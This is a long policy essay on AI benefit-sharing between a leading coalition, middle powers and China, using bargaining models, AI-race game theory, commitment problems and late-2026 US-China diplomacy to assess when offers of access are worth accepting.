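Chips are a clearer exception, since a country cannot buy them freely if it needs an export license. Markets are also slow to supply what makes AI useful in poor countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems, and that expected profits are too low to draw much private investment to poorer countries. So Talvera's grants for power lines are not redundant, even if its API discount mostly is. A recipient should run the test on each part of a package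 separately, because a coalition can bundle something scarce with many things the recipient could get anyway.

When the strongest models are not for sale, B rises relative to F, but r probably falls, because a government that considers a model too dangerous to sell is also more likely to withdraw it after an accident or a change in policy. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, suggests that the United States could offer assured access to frontier models for a few specialized uses in exchange for safety and security commitments. But it adds that countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. It also finds that commitments framed around catastrophic risks mean little to many governments, which worry more about jobs and development.

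### What it costs to lose access

Losing access to a model does the most damage where people have reorganized their work around it. A hospital that has let AI read most of its scans may no longer have enough radiologists to do without it. A firm whose product depends on a foreign API can no longer offer that product, and will probably lose its customers to competitors in countries that still have access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that switching will become more expensive as foreign platforms move from offices into factories and infrastructure, partly because workers will have learned skills specific to one platform.

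A large L also weakens the country in later negotiations. In the first example, the most it would give up for guaranteed access before signing is B − F, or 4 units. Once it depends on the model, losing access would take it from 10 to −8, so it might give up as much as 18 units to keep access. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A recipient can therefore lose heavily even if the coalition never cuts anything off, because the coalition can later demand more than the original agreement required. With the backup that cuts L to 2, the most the coalition could extract falls to 12.

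L is the least certain number in the test. There seem to be no published figures for how long a government takes to switch AI suppliers, or for what it costs a ministry to host a model itself. Switching probably takes anywhere from days to years. A program that sends text to one company's API can send it to another's after some testing, but moving a whole ministry's records and workflows is a large project. Building new capacity takes longest. In July 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centers, which it calls gigafactories, and Brookings does not expect the first to operate until about mid-2028. A government could get better numbers by moving one of its services to a backup for a week each year and recording what breaks.

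Backups vary widely in price. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier, so a rural clinic could keep a usable model on one computer. A model near the frontier needs far more hardware. A second supplier may be cheaper than the first for the same work, since Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points at 60 percent of the price. The extra cost comes from connecting, testing and maintaining two systems, and from training staff to use both.

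A country that hosts its AI models locally can still depend on foreign suppliers. Noetra, a Japanese initiative to build models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so it is exposed to American export rules. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) warns that relying on open models such as DeepSeek's or Meta's may still be a form of dependence. Sharma (2026) thinks China gives model weights away to sell the technology around them (*Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Still, a foreign government can stop future chips, updates and support much more easily than it can stop a model already running on local machines.

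A country could also keep L low by using less AI, but it would give up much of B. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend nearly the opposite, arguing that the race middle powers can compete in, and even lead, is adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that follows this advice gains more from the same access and is hurt more if it loses that access, so it has more reason to pay for a backup from the start.

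### Bargaining together

Suppose the coalition needs one site with cheap electricity for a data center, and would give up to 6 units of benefits for it. Three countries could host it, and each would lose 1 unit by doing so. If they negotiate separately, each has a reason to undercut the others, and the winner may get little more than 1 unit. By negotiating as a group, they can hold out for much more and divide it.

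A group can also improve the other terms of the test. Sharing the cost of a backup lowers L for every member, and buying or building an alternative that no member could afford alone raises F. If the members agree to respond together when one of them loses access, the coalition risks losing all of them in a dispute with one, which should raise r.

The group is hard to hold together because a member may gain more by signing alone. In the data center example, the coalition could offer one country 4 units to sign at once. That would leave the country 3 units ahead after its costs, compared with at most 1.7 if the group won the full 6 and divided the gain equally. Stanford FSI expects this kind of pressure on middle powers. It thinks they need common purchasing standards to make an organized alternative to American and Chinese technology viable, and that Washington may respond with bilateral deals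 that stop the alternative from emerging. It also warns that a country may be able to use a source of leverage only once, since its customers will then look for other suppliers.

The most detailed recent plan, from Brookings, proposes that Japan, South Korea and Europe pool large training runs, compute and testing, while each country keeps control of its own applications. Countries would get access in proportion to what they contribute, and large allocations would need a supermajority, so that no single member could block them. Members would keep using American suppliers and cheap Chinese open-weight models. The aim is to have enough alternatives that depending on one supplier does not lead to political subordination.

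Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Anton Leicht has estimated that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's introduction to an interview with him. For comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

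Purchasing power may be easier to pool. EU public authorities spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, works and services, compared with at most 10 billion euros of public money for the gigafactories. Brookings argues that governments should commit part of this spending to jointly developed systems, so that companies can borrow against guaranteed orders. It contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and binding launch orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. A declaration of common principles would probably not produce one either.

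García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, recommend that countries dependent on the United States or China coordinate what each specializes in. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, reports that a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts has urged Canada and the European Union to outline a Middle Power Charter that would include cooperation on essential technologies. Chatham House (2026), in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, recommends that Britain help bring middle powers together.

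These writers disagree about how openly to use leverage. Winter-Levy and coauthors think that holding a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future they examine. Europe, Japan and South Korea hold several, including lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Brookings would rather not use them to apply pressure, because Washington could retaliate by adding conditions to chip licenses or using its security relationships to discourage members. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects to a different bargain, in which Europe would host American companies' data centers in return for access to their models. She expects this to deepen Europe's dependence. She has a point if the host cannot credibly threaten to interrupt the data centers, because it would be giving up electricity and land for a promise it cannot enforce.

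Most of these plans are for countries that are already rich or make something the United States needs. Wiaterek and Snoeij want poorer countries to coordinate too. They suggest that India could lead because it is OpenAI's second-largest market and could demand both access to frontier models and the means to build them locally. Countries like Talvera could start smaller, by sharing the work of choosing, adapting and testing a backup model, much of which costs about the same for five countries as for one. If that work cost $300 million a year, it would be too expensive for Talvera alone, because a backup is worth only up to $180 million a year to it. If five similar countries split the bill equally, each would pay $60 million, leaving Talvera up to $120 million a year for the chips and staff to run the model.

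## Making the offer to a rival that could still win

A country like Talvera was never going to build a frontier model, so it can judge an offer by what access is worth and how long it will last. China could win the race, and it would give up that chance by promising to stop. Its alternative to accepting the offer is to keep racing, and what the coalition shares can make that alternative better. Cheap medical AI doesn't change Talvera's alternatives, but a large shipment of chips improves China's prospects if it takes the chips and keeps racing.

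Amodei's entente strategy can succeed only if the worst adversaries give up competing, so China must accept the offer for it to work. If every country except China joined the coalition, the race would continue, with the same pressure to neglect safety and the same danger that one side would attack before falling too far behind.

### The rival's decision

Suppose that winning is worth W to the rival and that it has a chance p of winning. The coalition offers it a share s of W, and k is the chance that the coalition keeps this promise. The rival's racing also makes a catastrophe more likely, such as a war or an AI system that nobody can control. Call the added probability d and the damage to the rival D. The rival does better to stop if

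ksW > pW − dD

The left side is the promise's expected value to the rival, and the right side is the expected value of racing. Take W = 100, p = 0.3, d = 0.1, D = 100 and s = 0.4. Racing is worth 30 − 10 = 20, and the promise is worth 40 if the coalition keeps it, so the rival stops if k is above 0.5. Now suppose the coalition hands over advanced technology at the start, and this raises p to 0.45. Refusing the offer becomes more attractive because racing is now worth 35, so the rival stops only if k is above 0.875.

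These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure W or p, but they show which terms matter most.

| Change from the first example | The rival stops if k is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Shared technology raises p to 0.45 | 0.875 |
| The rival thinks its racing adds no danger (d = 0) | 0.75 |
| The coalition offers half of W | 0.4 |
| The coalition's lead cuts p to 0.2 | 0.25 |
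| The coalition's lead cuts p to 0.1 | 0, so almost any offer is enough |

There is also a limit to what the coalition would give. Assume that winning is worth 100 to it as well, that a race exposes it to the same expected damage of 10, and that whatever it gives the rival comes out of its own gains. If both sides race, the coalition can expect 70 − 10 = 60. If the rival stops, the coalition is sure to win, so it can give away up to 40 and be no worse off than if it had raced. A rival that fully trusted the coalition would accept 20, so any share between 0.2 and 0.4 suits both sides. The whole range comes from avoiding the damage of a race. If neither side thought racing was dangerous, the rival would want at least 30 and the coalition would give at most 30, which leaves nothing to bargain over. Benefits that both can enjoy at once, such as new medicines, would widen the range, but military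 superiority would not, because only one side can have it.

The 0.4 share in the example is already the most this coalition would willingly give, so if k is below 0.5, the coalition cannot make up for the rival's distrust by offering more. And k may well be low, because a coalition that has won no longer needs the rival's cooperation.

So far, losing has counted as zero. A government that expects the winner to dominate it would count losing as a serious harm, X. It suffers this harm if it races and loses, and also if it stops and the coalition breaks its word. The condition becomes

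k > (p(W + X) − dD) / (sW + X)

With X = 50, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.5 to 0.39, because a rival with a 30 percent chance of winning has a lot to fear from racing. As X grows, the threshold approaches p, and the share hardly matters. The rival's decision then depends mainly on whether the coalition is more likely to keep its word than the rival is to win.

### How racing adds to the danger

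The formula uses a fixed value for the danger of racing, but that danger depends on how the two sides race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

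A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. More enmity and more competitors both lead to less safety. A larger μ leads to more, because differences in skill then decide the race and a team gains little by taking risks. For two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

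| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, which is a problem for any agreement that requires the two sides to show each other their work. Less enmity reduces the risk in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to lower it. Their model therefore supports sharing technology to build trust, but it assumes that no team can drop out and that sharing does not change anyone's capability, so it does not cover the possibility that the technology helps the recipient win.

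### When narrowing the gap makes a race worse

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), focuses on the gap between the competitors. In its model, two states gradually learn about a powerful and risky technology, and one starts ahead. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. The most capable version it can build is the most likely to win but also to cause a disaster. A state that has learned enough can deploy a weaker version that it understands better, and a state that has mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing reduces it by e, which is again the level of enmity and is always less than 1.

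Helping the laggard catch up can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on what the laggard would do without help. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits. Helping it catch up then raises the risk, because two states are ready to deploy instead of one. But if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough that it might win, the laggard will gamble on technology it barely understands. In that case, catching up makes it more cautious, because it can get the same performance with less risk.

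China looks more like the capable laggard, since its models are close to the frontier. If enmity is also high, sharing technology could make an accident less likely but a Chinese victory more likely, and a coalition would have to decide which outcome worries it more. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating the gap as the main thing to adjust. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk, so they think building institutions that create trust may be more effective.

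They also find that sharing safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful AI they can whenever the risk of that causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Just above 17 percent, the laggard holds back. A small safety improvement that lowers the risk from 18 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A large improvement still helps, and so does a small one if the states would have deployed anyway. Before sharing safety methods, a coalition therefore has reason to check whether its rival is holding back out of caution.

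### Trading knowledge for restraint

The competitors cannot make a deal in either of these models. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a draft, adds that possibility. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

A leader and a laggard each decide whether to pay for research, which produces discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Every discovery has some immediate value, and more if only one side has it. At some unknown point, a discovery brings "transformative AI", which benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the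 deal, both go back to racing.

The bargain often works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large, which has been called the Goldilocks effect. In one numerical example, both sides keep to the bargain if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because the laggard is no longer enough of a threat.

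High stakes can help prevent a race. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because a race is no longer bad enough to justify sharing to avoid it. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, nothing prevents a race, because research is worthwhile even for a laggard with no hope of winning. This matters because AI models are now valuable products. A condition that stopped all Chinese AI research would probably fail for this reason, whereas one limited to the most dangerous systems would leave China most of the commercial gains. Stafford and Trager note that a real agreement could allow research in related areas.

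Offering the laggard money can fail because the gap grows while the laggard does no research, until the leader can stop paying without fear that the race will resume. A laggard that foresees this will not agree to the deal. Money does work for some parameter values in the model, including some for which sharing knowledge does not. It is most likely to fail when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Offering access to an AI model through an API would presumably have the same weakness, since the rival could use the AI model without learning how to build one.

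Shared knowledge, by contrast, keeps the rival close enough to resume racing, which gives the coalition a reason to keep sharing. In the worked example, sharing technology raised the required k from 0.5 to 0.875 because a large transfer at the start narrows the gap and raises p. If the coalition releases old discoveries at the rate it makes new ones, p can stay near 0.3 and the required k near 0.5. The actual k should also rise, because the rival can punish a broken promise. The coalition should therefore offer a rival a schedule of small transfers, releasing each discovery after a fixed delay.

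Even this bargain does not cover what the entente strategy promises. The leader does not share the final discovery, and the laggard accepts because of what it receives before transformative AI arrives, when the model ends. Amodei and Aschenbrenner, by contrast, promise adversaries benefits after the contest is decided, when the threat to resume racing is gone.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a simple ban. Other countries objected that it was discriminatory, and from 1967 the superpowers added guarantees of civilian assistance. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The effect of the assistance is disputed. Some studies find that countries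 that receive it are more likely to seek a bomb, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons program less likely.

The treaty is a seriously flawed precedent for an offer to China, because the main rival of the United States then, the Soviet Union, helped write it and kept its own weapons. The countries that accepted restraint were behind both superpowers. The treaty is therefore better evidence that such an offer can work with middle powers than that it can persuade a leading rival to stop.

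### Whether a bid for dominance provokes the rival

All these models begin with a race, or with two states that could start one, but a coalition could also help cause the race it hopes to end. Under the entente strategy, China would see the bid for military superiority years before it saw any benefits. Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, partly because it risks preventive war. The belief that superintelligence would let one state dominate another can lead one side to race and the other to attack before its opponent succeeds.

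*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), argues more broadly that racing is not in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. It starts from the view it opposes and revises that view in three steps. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a country, but only their order is meaningful.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the other country races |
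|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The second row allows for several dangers, including war, misuse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only some of these dangers, and racing makes this harder to achieve. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

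For the third row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an advantage big enough for domination probably requires a large lead, not just first place. A rival that is behind can stay close by stealing model weights or training its own model on the leader's outputs, and it can sabotage the leader's data centers.

The last row is a stag hunt, in which each country does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Taking the numbers literally, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. This result depends nearly entirely on the gains from cooperation, which only the last row includes. In the third row, a country gains nothing by racing alone but still loses if only the other races, so a cautious government would race. A benefit-sharing offer could supply some of the gains from cooperation, provided it came early and the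 rival did not see the offer as part of a plan to defeat it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that whether China races depends partly on what the United States does. In 2025, they thought the two countries were not yet in a real race to AGI, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models had open weights. If so, an open American bid for dominance might persuade China to start racing. This part of their argument is the most likely to become outdated, because it depends on how governments were behaving at the time.

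A rival that cannot win might still be able to stop anyone else from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that the major powers could deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to derail any such project with covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centers. It called this mutual assured AI malfunction. If the paper is right, the formula at the start of this section leaves out one of the rival's options. China could refuse the offer, fall behind, and still prevent the coalition from using its lead. It would then demand more to stop competing, since it would be giving up its ability to sabotage as well as its chance of winning.

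Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence of this kind could at best work for a while. Better chips and algorithms will eventually make the largest data centers, which are the most obvious targets, unnecessary. If developers learn to defend their projects against hackers and spies, missiles may be the only threat left, and a government could fire them because it misjudged what a data center was doing. But they expect an unrestrained race to raise the risk of nuclear war too, and they do not claim to know which is worse.

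Supporters of the entente can reply that provoking the rival matters only if the rival has a better option than accepting the offer. When the coalition's lead cuts p to 0.1 in the worked example, racing is worth nothing to the rival, so it should take almost any offer. Stafford and Trager find a similar "hopeless laggard effect": if ordinary discoveries are not too valuable, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without any deal.

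The reply is right about a rival that is already hopelessly behind, but the coalition must first build that lead. As p falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the rival is losing but still capable, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that this is when a hostile state takes the greatest risks. Sabotaging a data center also takes far fewer resources than building a better model. And although a larger lead makes the rival more willing to accept the offer, it gives the coalition less reason to honor it. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader keeps sharing with a distant laggard only if it badly wants to prevent the accidents that the laggard's research would cause.

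### The gap and the talks in late 2026

By the end of 2026, China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best models on sale, by Raschka's measure. The Paris Peace Forum estimated in 2025 that the United States had five times as much AI compute as China. Neither figure can be converted directly into p, and the compute advantage could widen the gap in models later. But when a rival is only a few months behind, both it and the coalition have reason to think it could still win.

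The United States lets China buy good chips but not the best ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's second-tier H200 (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind".

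The November 2026 rule on data-center customers also makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau described such rentals as a way around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19 and requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies.

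Selling a rival second-tier chips is a little like the bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, since the rival gets older technology while the leader keeps the newest. But Bessent mentioned no promise of restraint in return. China has also placed few orders, and if it hesitates to buy chips that come with no duty to stop racing, it is unlikely to stop racing to get them. Price or performance may explain some of this reluctance, but if Bessent is right about the cause, China cares more about having a supply that Washington cannot cut off.

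The two governments have at least begun to talk about AI. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

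Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

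The meeting did not settle the competition. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke against global rules that could constrain AI. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American labs needed to keep their lead. He described no offer to share AI's benefits with China in return for restraint.

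If the agreement on military AI works, it will make an accidental war less likely, which would lower d in the worked example. But a safer race is also more attractive. Halving d to 0.05 raises the value of racing from 20 to 25 and the required k from 0.5 to 0.625. This doesn't justify keeping the race dangerous, but it does mean that such agreements cannot replace an offer to stop unless they also give each side more reason to believe the other's promises.

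## Making the promise credible

Whether a country should accept an offer depends heavily on the chance that the coalition will keep its word (r for Talvera and k for a rival). That chance depends on what the coalition will want when the time comes to share. By then it may be much richer and stronger than when it made the promise.

Schelling illustrated the difficulty in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) with the right to be sued, which textbooks list among a corporation's privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because lenders would doubt that it would repay. Powerful governments have the same problem. No court can make the United States keep a promise to China, so China has little reason to believe one.

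Timing makes this worse, because the coalition has to share the benefits after the recipient has already done what the coalition wanted. *Credible Commitments* points out that a promise has to be carried out when it succeeds, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it fails.

### Bargains that strengthen the promiser

A promise is least credible when the bargain itself, or the passage of time, makes the promiser stronger. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that this can lead rational states to fight even if they understand each other's strength and aims perfectly. Suppose one state is growing stronger, and its neighbor would leave it alone in return for a promise not to demand more later. Once it is stronger, the state could break that promise, and the neighbor would have to give way. The neighbor may therefore attack while it still can, to avoid having to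 accept worse terms later.

One of Fearon's examples is Finland's refusal in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns could have spared the islands, but they doubted that Stalin would stop there. A rival that gives up its frontier AI program makes the same kind of concession, because it strengthens the country whose promise it relies on.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a growing state can credibly promise at most what would be left after it had secured all it could by force. If a coalition could secure 95 percent of the future gains from AI by force, nobody should believe its promise to share more than 5 percent.

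Powell also works out when the declining state prefers to fight. If both states are patient and a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, peace breaks down once one side's chance of winning is due to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to cause one. A nuclear war would probably destroy that much, so a rival might keep the peace even if it doesn't believe the coalition's offer. Sabotage of a data center destroys far less, so a smaller shift could provoke it.

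### Why a decisive AI lead is an extreme case

States that break their promises usually suffer consequences. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and identifies the main penalty as the reaction of other countries, which may cut back trade and military cooperation. But by definition, the rest of the world cannot meaningfully constrain a country with a decisive strategic advantage. The essay puts the chance that a country would gain such an advantage by developing superintelligence alone at more than 50 percent.

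The advantage might also be permanent. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and a country that expects to lose its lead has reason to treat others well in the meantime. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* interprets Amodei's "eternal 1991" as a lead that the United States and its allies would keep forever. If they expected to keep it, they would not have this reason to treat others well.

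Repeated dealings often make promises credible, but not when one broken promise could end the relationship for good, because the victim could not retaliate. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. *The Manhattan Trap* considers the AI race self-defeating, but likewise concludes that no realistic commitment can change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

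### When a leader keeps its promise

A leader with a smaller advantage still needs other countries, and a simple model shows how much it must need them for its promise to be credible. Each year the recipient cooperates first, which is worth v to the leader. The leader then shares its benefits, which costs it c. If the leader ever fails to share, the recipient never cooperates again. The leader values a gain next year at a fraction δ of the same gain this year.

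When the time comes to share, the leader has already had this year's cooperation. If it breaks its promise, it saves c and gets nothing more. If it keeps its promise every year, it pays c now and gains v − c in each later year. It does at least as well by keeping its promise if

δ(v − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ c

which simplifies to

δv ≥ c

With v = 10, c = 4 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 9 and the leader keeps its promise. Cheating would save it 4 but lose it future gains worth 54. If AI replaces much of what the partner supplied, such as skilled labor, minerals or a market for exports, and v falls to 4, the left side drops to 3.6 and the leader stops sharing.

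If everyone knows that v will fall to 4 in year six, cooperation fails from the first year. The leader won't share from year six on, so the recipient won't cooperate then. In year five, the leader therefore has no future cooperation to protect, and it would accept the recipient's help and then not share. The recipient foresees this and doesn't cooperate in year five either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year.

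If nobody knows when v will collapse, the bargain can last for a while. Let h be the chance each year that v collapses for good. The leader keeps sharing as long as δ(1 − h)v ≥ c, which in the first example means h below about 56 percent, but it still stops once v collapses. On these terms, a recipient could reasonably trade yearly cooperation for yearly benefits, but it should not give up anything now for benefits due after the collapse.

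Only cooperation that the recipient can withdraw counts toward v. A country can stop supplying minerals, but once it has dismantled its AI program and lost its engineers, rebuilding may take years, so it cannot credibly threaten to restart the program.

### Delivering in advance

If a leader wants others to believe its promise, it can hand over benefits before it has a reason to keep them. Schelling recommended splitting a large exchange into small ones. He imagined two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the whole million, but if they take turns making small donations, neither risks more than one small donation. A coalition could similarly deliver some chips after each step a recipient takes.

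Both sides must be able to tell whether each installment has arrived. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies. But it had not set the amounts they would otherwise receive, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded anyone. A promise to "share the benefits of AI" has the same defect, which can be avoided by promising a specific amount by a specific date, such as 5,000 chips by June.

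Small exchanges can also build trust for larger ones. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could help build that trust as well as handle incidents.

Each installment must have only a small effect on the balance of power, whatever it costs. Powell shows that rivals can trade territory peacefully if each transfer changes the military balance only slightly, but that a transfer that includes a strategic position, such as a mountain pass, can be too important to concede. A single AI model might also be too important to hand over. Early delivery also shifts risk to the coalition because, as Stafford and Trager point out, a rival can keep a large installment and go on racing. The coalition also can't deliver in advance medicines or machines that superintelligence has yet to invent.

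### Money and shares in escrow

The leader could also deposit money with a third party, which would pay it to the recipient if the leader broke its promise. With a deposit of b, the leader keeps its promise if δv + (1 − δ)b ≥ c. With c = 4 and δ = 0.9, the deposit must be at least this large:

| Yearly value of the recipient's cooperation | Deposit needed | Same amount in years of sharing |
|---|---|---|
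| 10 | None | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 40 | 10 |

A modest deposit would be enough to make the bargain that failed when v fell to 4 work. But if the leader no longer needs the recipient at all, the deposit must be worth as much as everything the leader has promised.

Such a deposit may be impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) notes that escrow cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet. Suppose a country promises 1 percent of its income each year after AI has made it a hundred times richer. One year's payment would equal its entire current annual income, and it could not deposit ten times that amount today.

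Company shares partly solve this problem because they are a claim on future profits, and a trustee could hold them for the recipient from the start. But the leader could tax the profits heavily, or move the most valuable work to a government project that has no shareholders. A recipient should also ask which governments could freeze its deposit, which depends partly on where the account is held. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

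### Chips and weights in the recipient's hands

If the chips are in the recipient's own buildings, the leader would have to send soldiers or saboteurs to take them back. That protects the recipient well until the leader has overwhelming military power, but the chips lose their relative value much sooner. If the leading developers double their compute every year, a stock equal to a tenth of theirs today will equal about 1 percent of theirs in three years. Chips also break, and the recipient may depend on the maker for software and spare parts. If the chips had a remote off switch, the leader could again decide whether the recipient gets to use them.

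Downloaded weights protect even better against withdrawal, but they don't guarantee access to the next model. The coalition could promise to release every model after a year's delay, but it would still have to decide each time whether to go through with the release.

One compromise comes from the software business, where a company deposits its source code with an agent that releases it to customers if the company goes bankrupt. A coalition could deposit the weights of its current model with a neutral country, which would release them to the recipient if the coalition cut off access without cause. The coalition would have to keep replacing the deposited model with newer ones, and the recipient would notice if it stopped. The deposit would also attract thieves, so the arrangement suits a medical model much better than one that could help someone build a weapon.

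### Treaties, statutes and contracts

Law can give a recipient something like Schelling's right to sue, though governments can change the law. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but George W. Bush withdrew the country from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. Agreements the Senate never approved are even weaker. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. A statute binds a president more firmly, but a later Congress can repeal it.

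A recipient may get better protection from a commercial contract. If an AI company promises ten years of access and stops after three, the recipient can take it to arbitration and ask courts in most countries to enforce the award against the company's assets. But such contracts usually excuse the company if its own government forbids the sale, and the US government briefly restricted access to the most powerful systems in June 2026. The recipient could ask for a contract that guarantees compensation even in that case, but the company would charge for the risk.

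Law can at least slow a withdrawal. Bush had to give six months' notice before leaving the treaty. Talvera's ministries might need two years to move to another cloud, so Talvera should ask for two years' notice to reduce its losses if the deal ended.

### Making the leader need its partners

Some supporters of Pax Silica trust mutual dependence more than law. In the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, argues that no country controls everything AI requires. American developers need chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and specialty chemicals from Japan. He also says that a country that builds its digital infrastructure on American chips, clouds and models will face switching costs for decades.

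Only the first of these points makes the American promise more credible, because it keeps v high, whereas switching costs bind only the recipient. Fedasiuk himself warns that Washington would provoke a backlash if it treated its partners as vassals.

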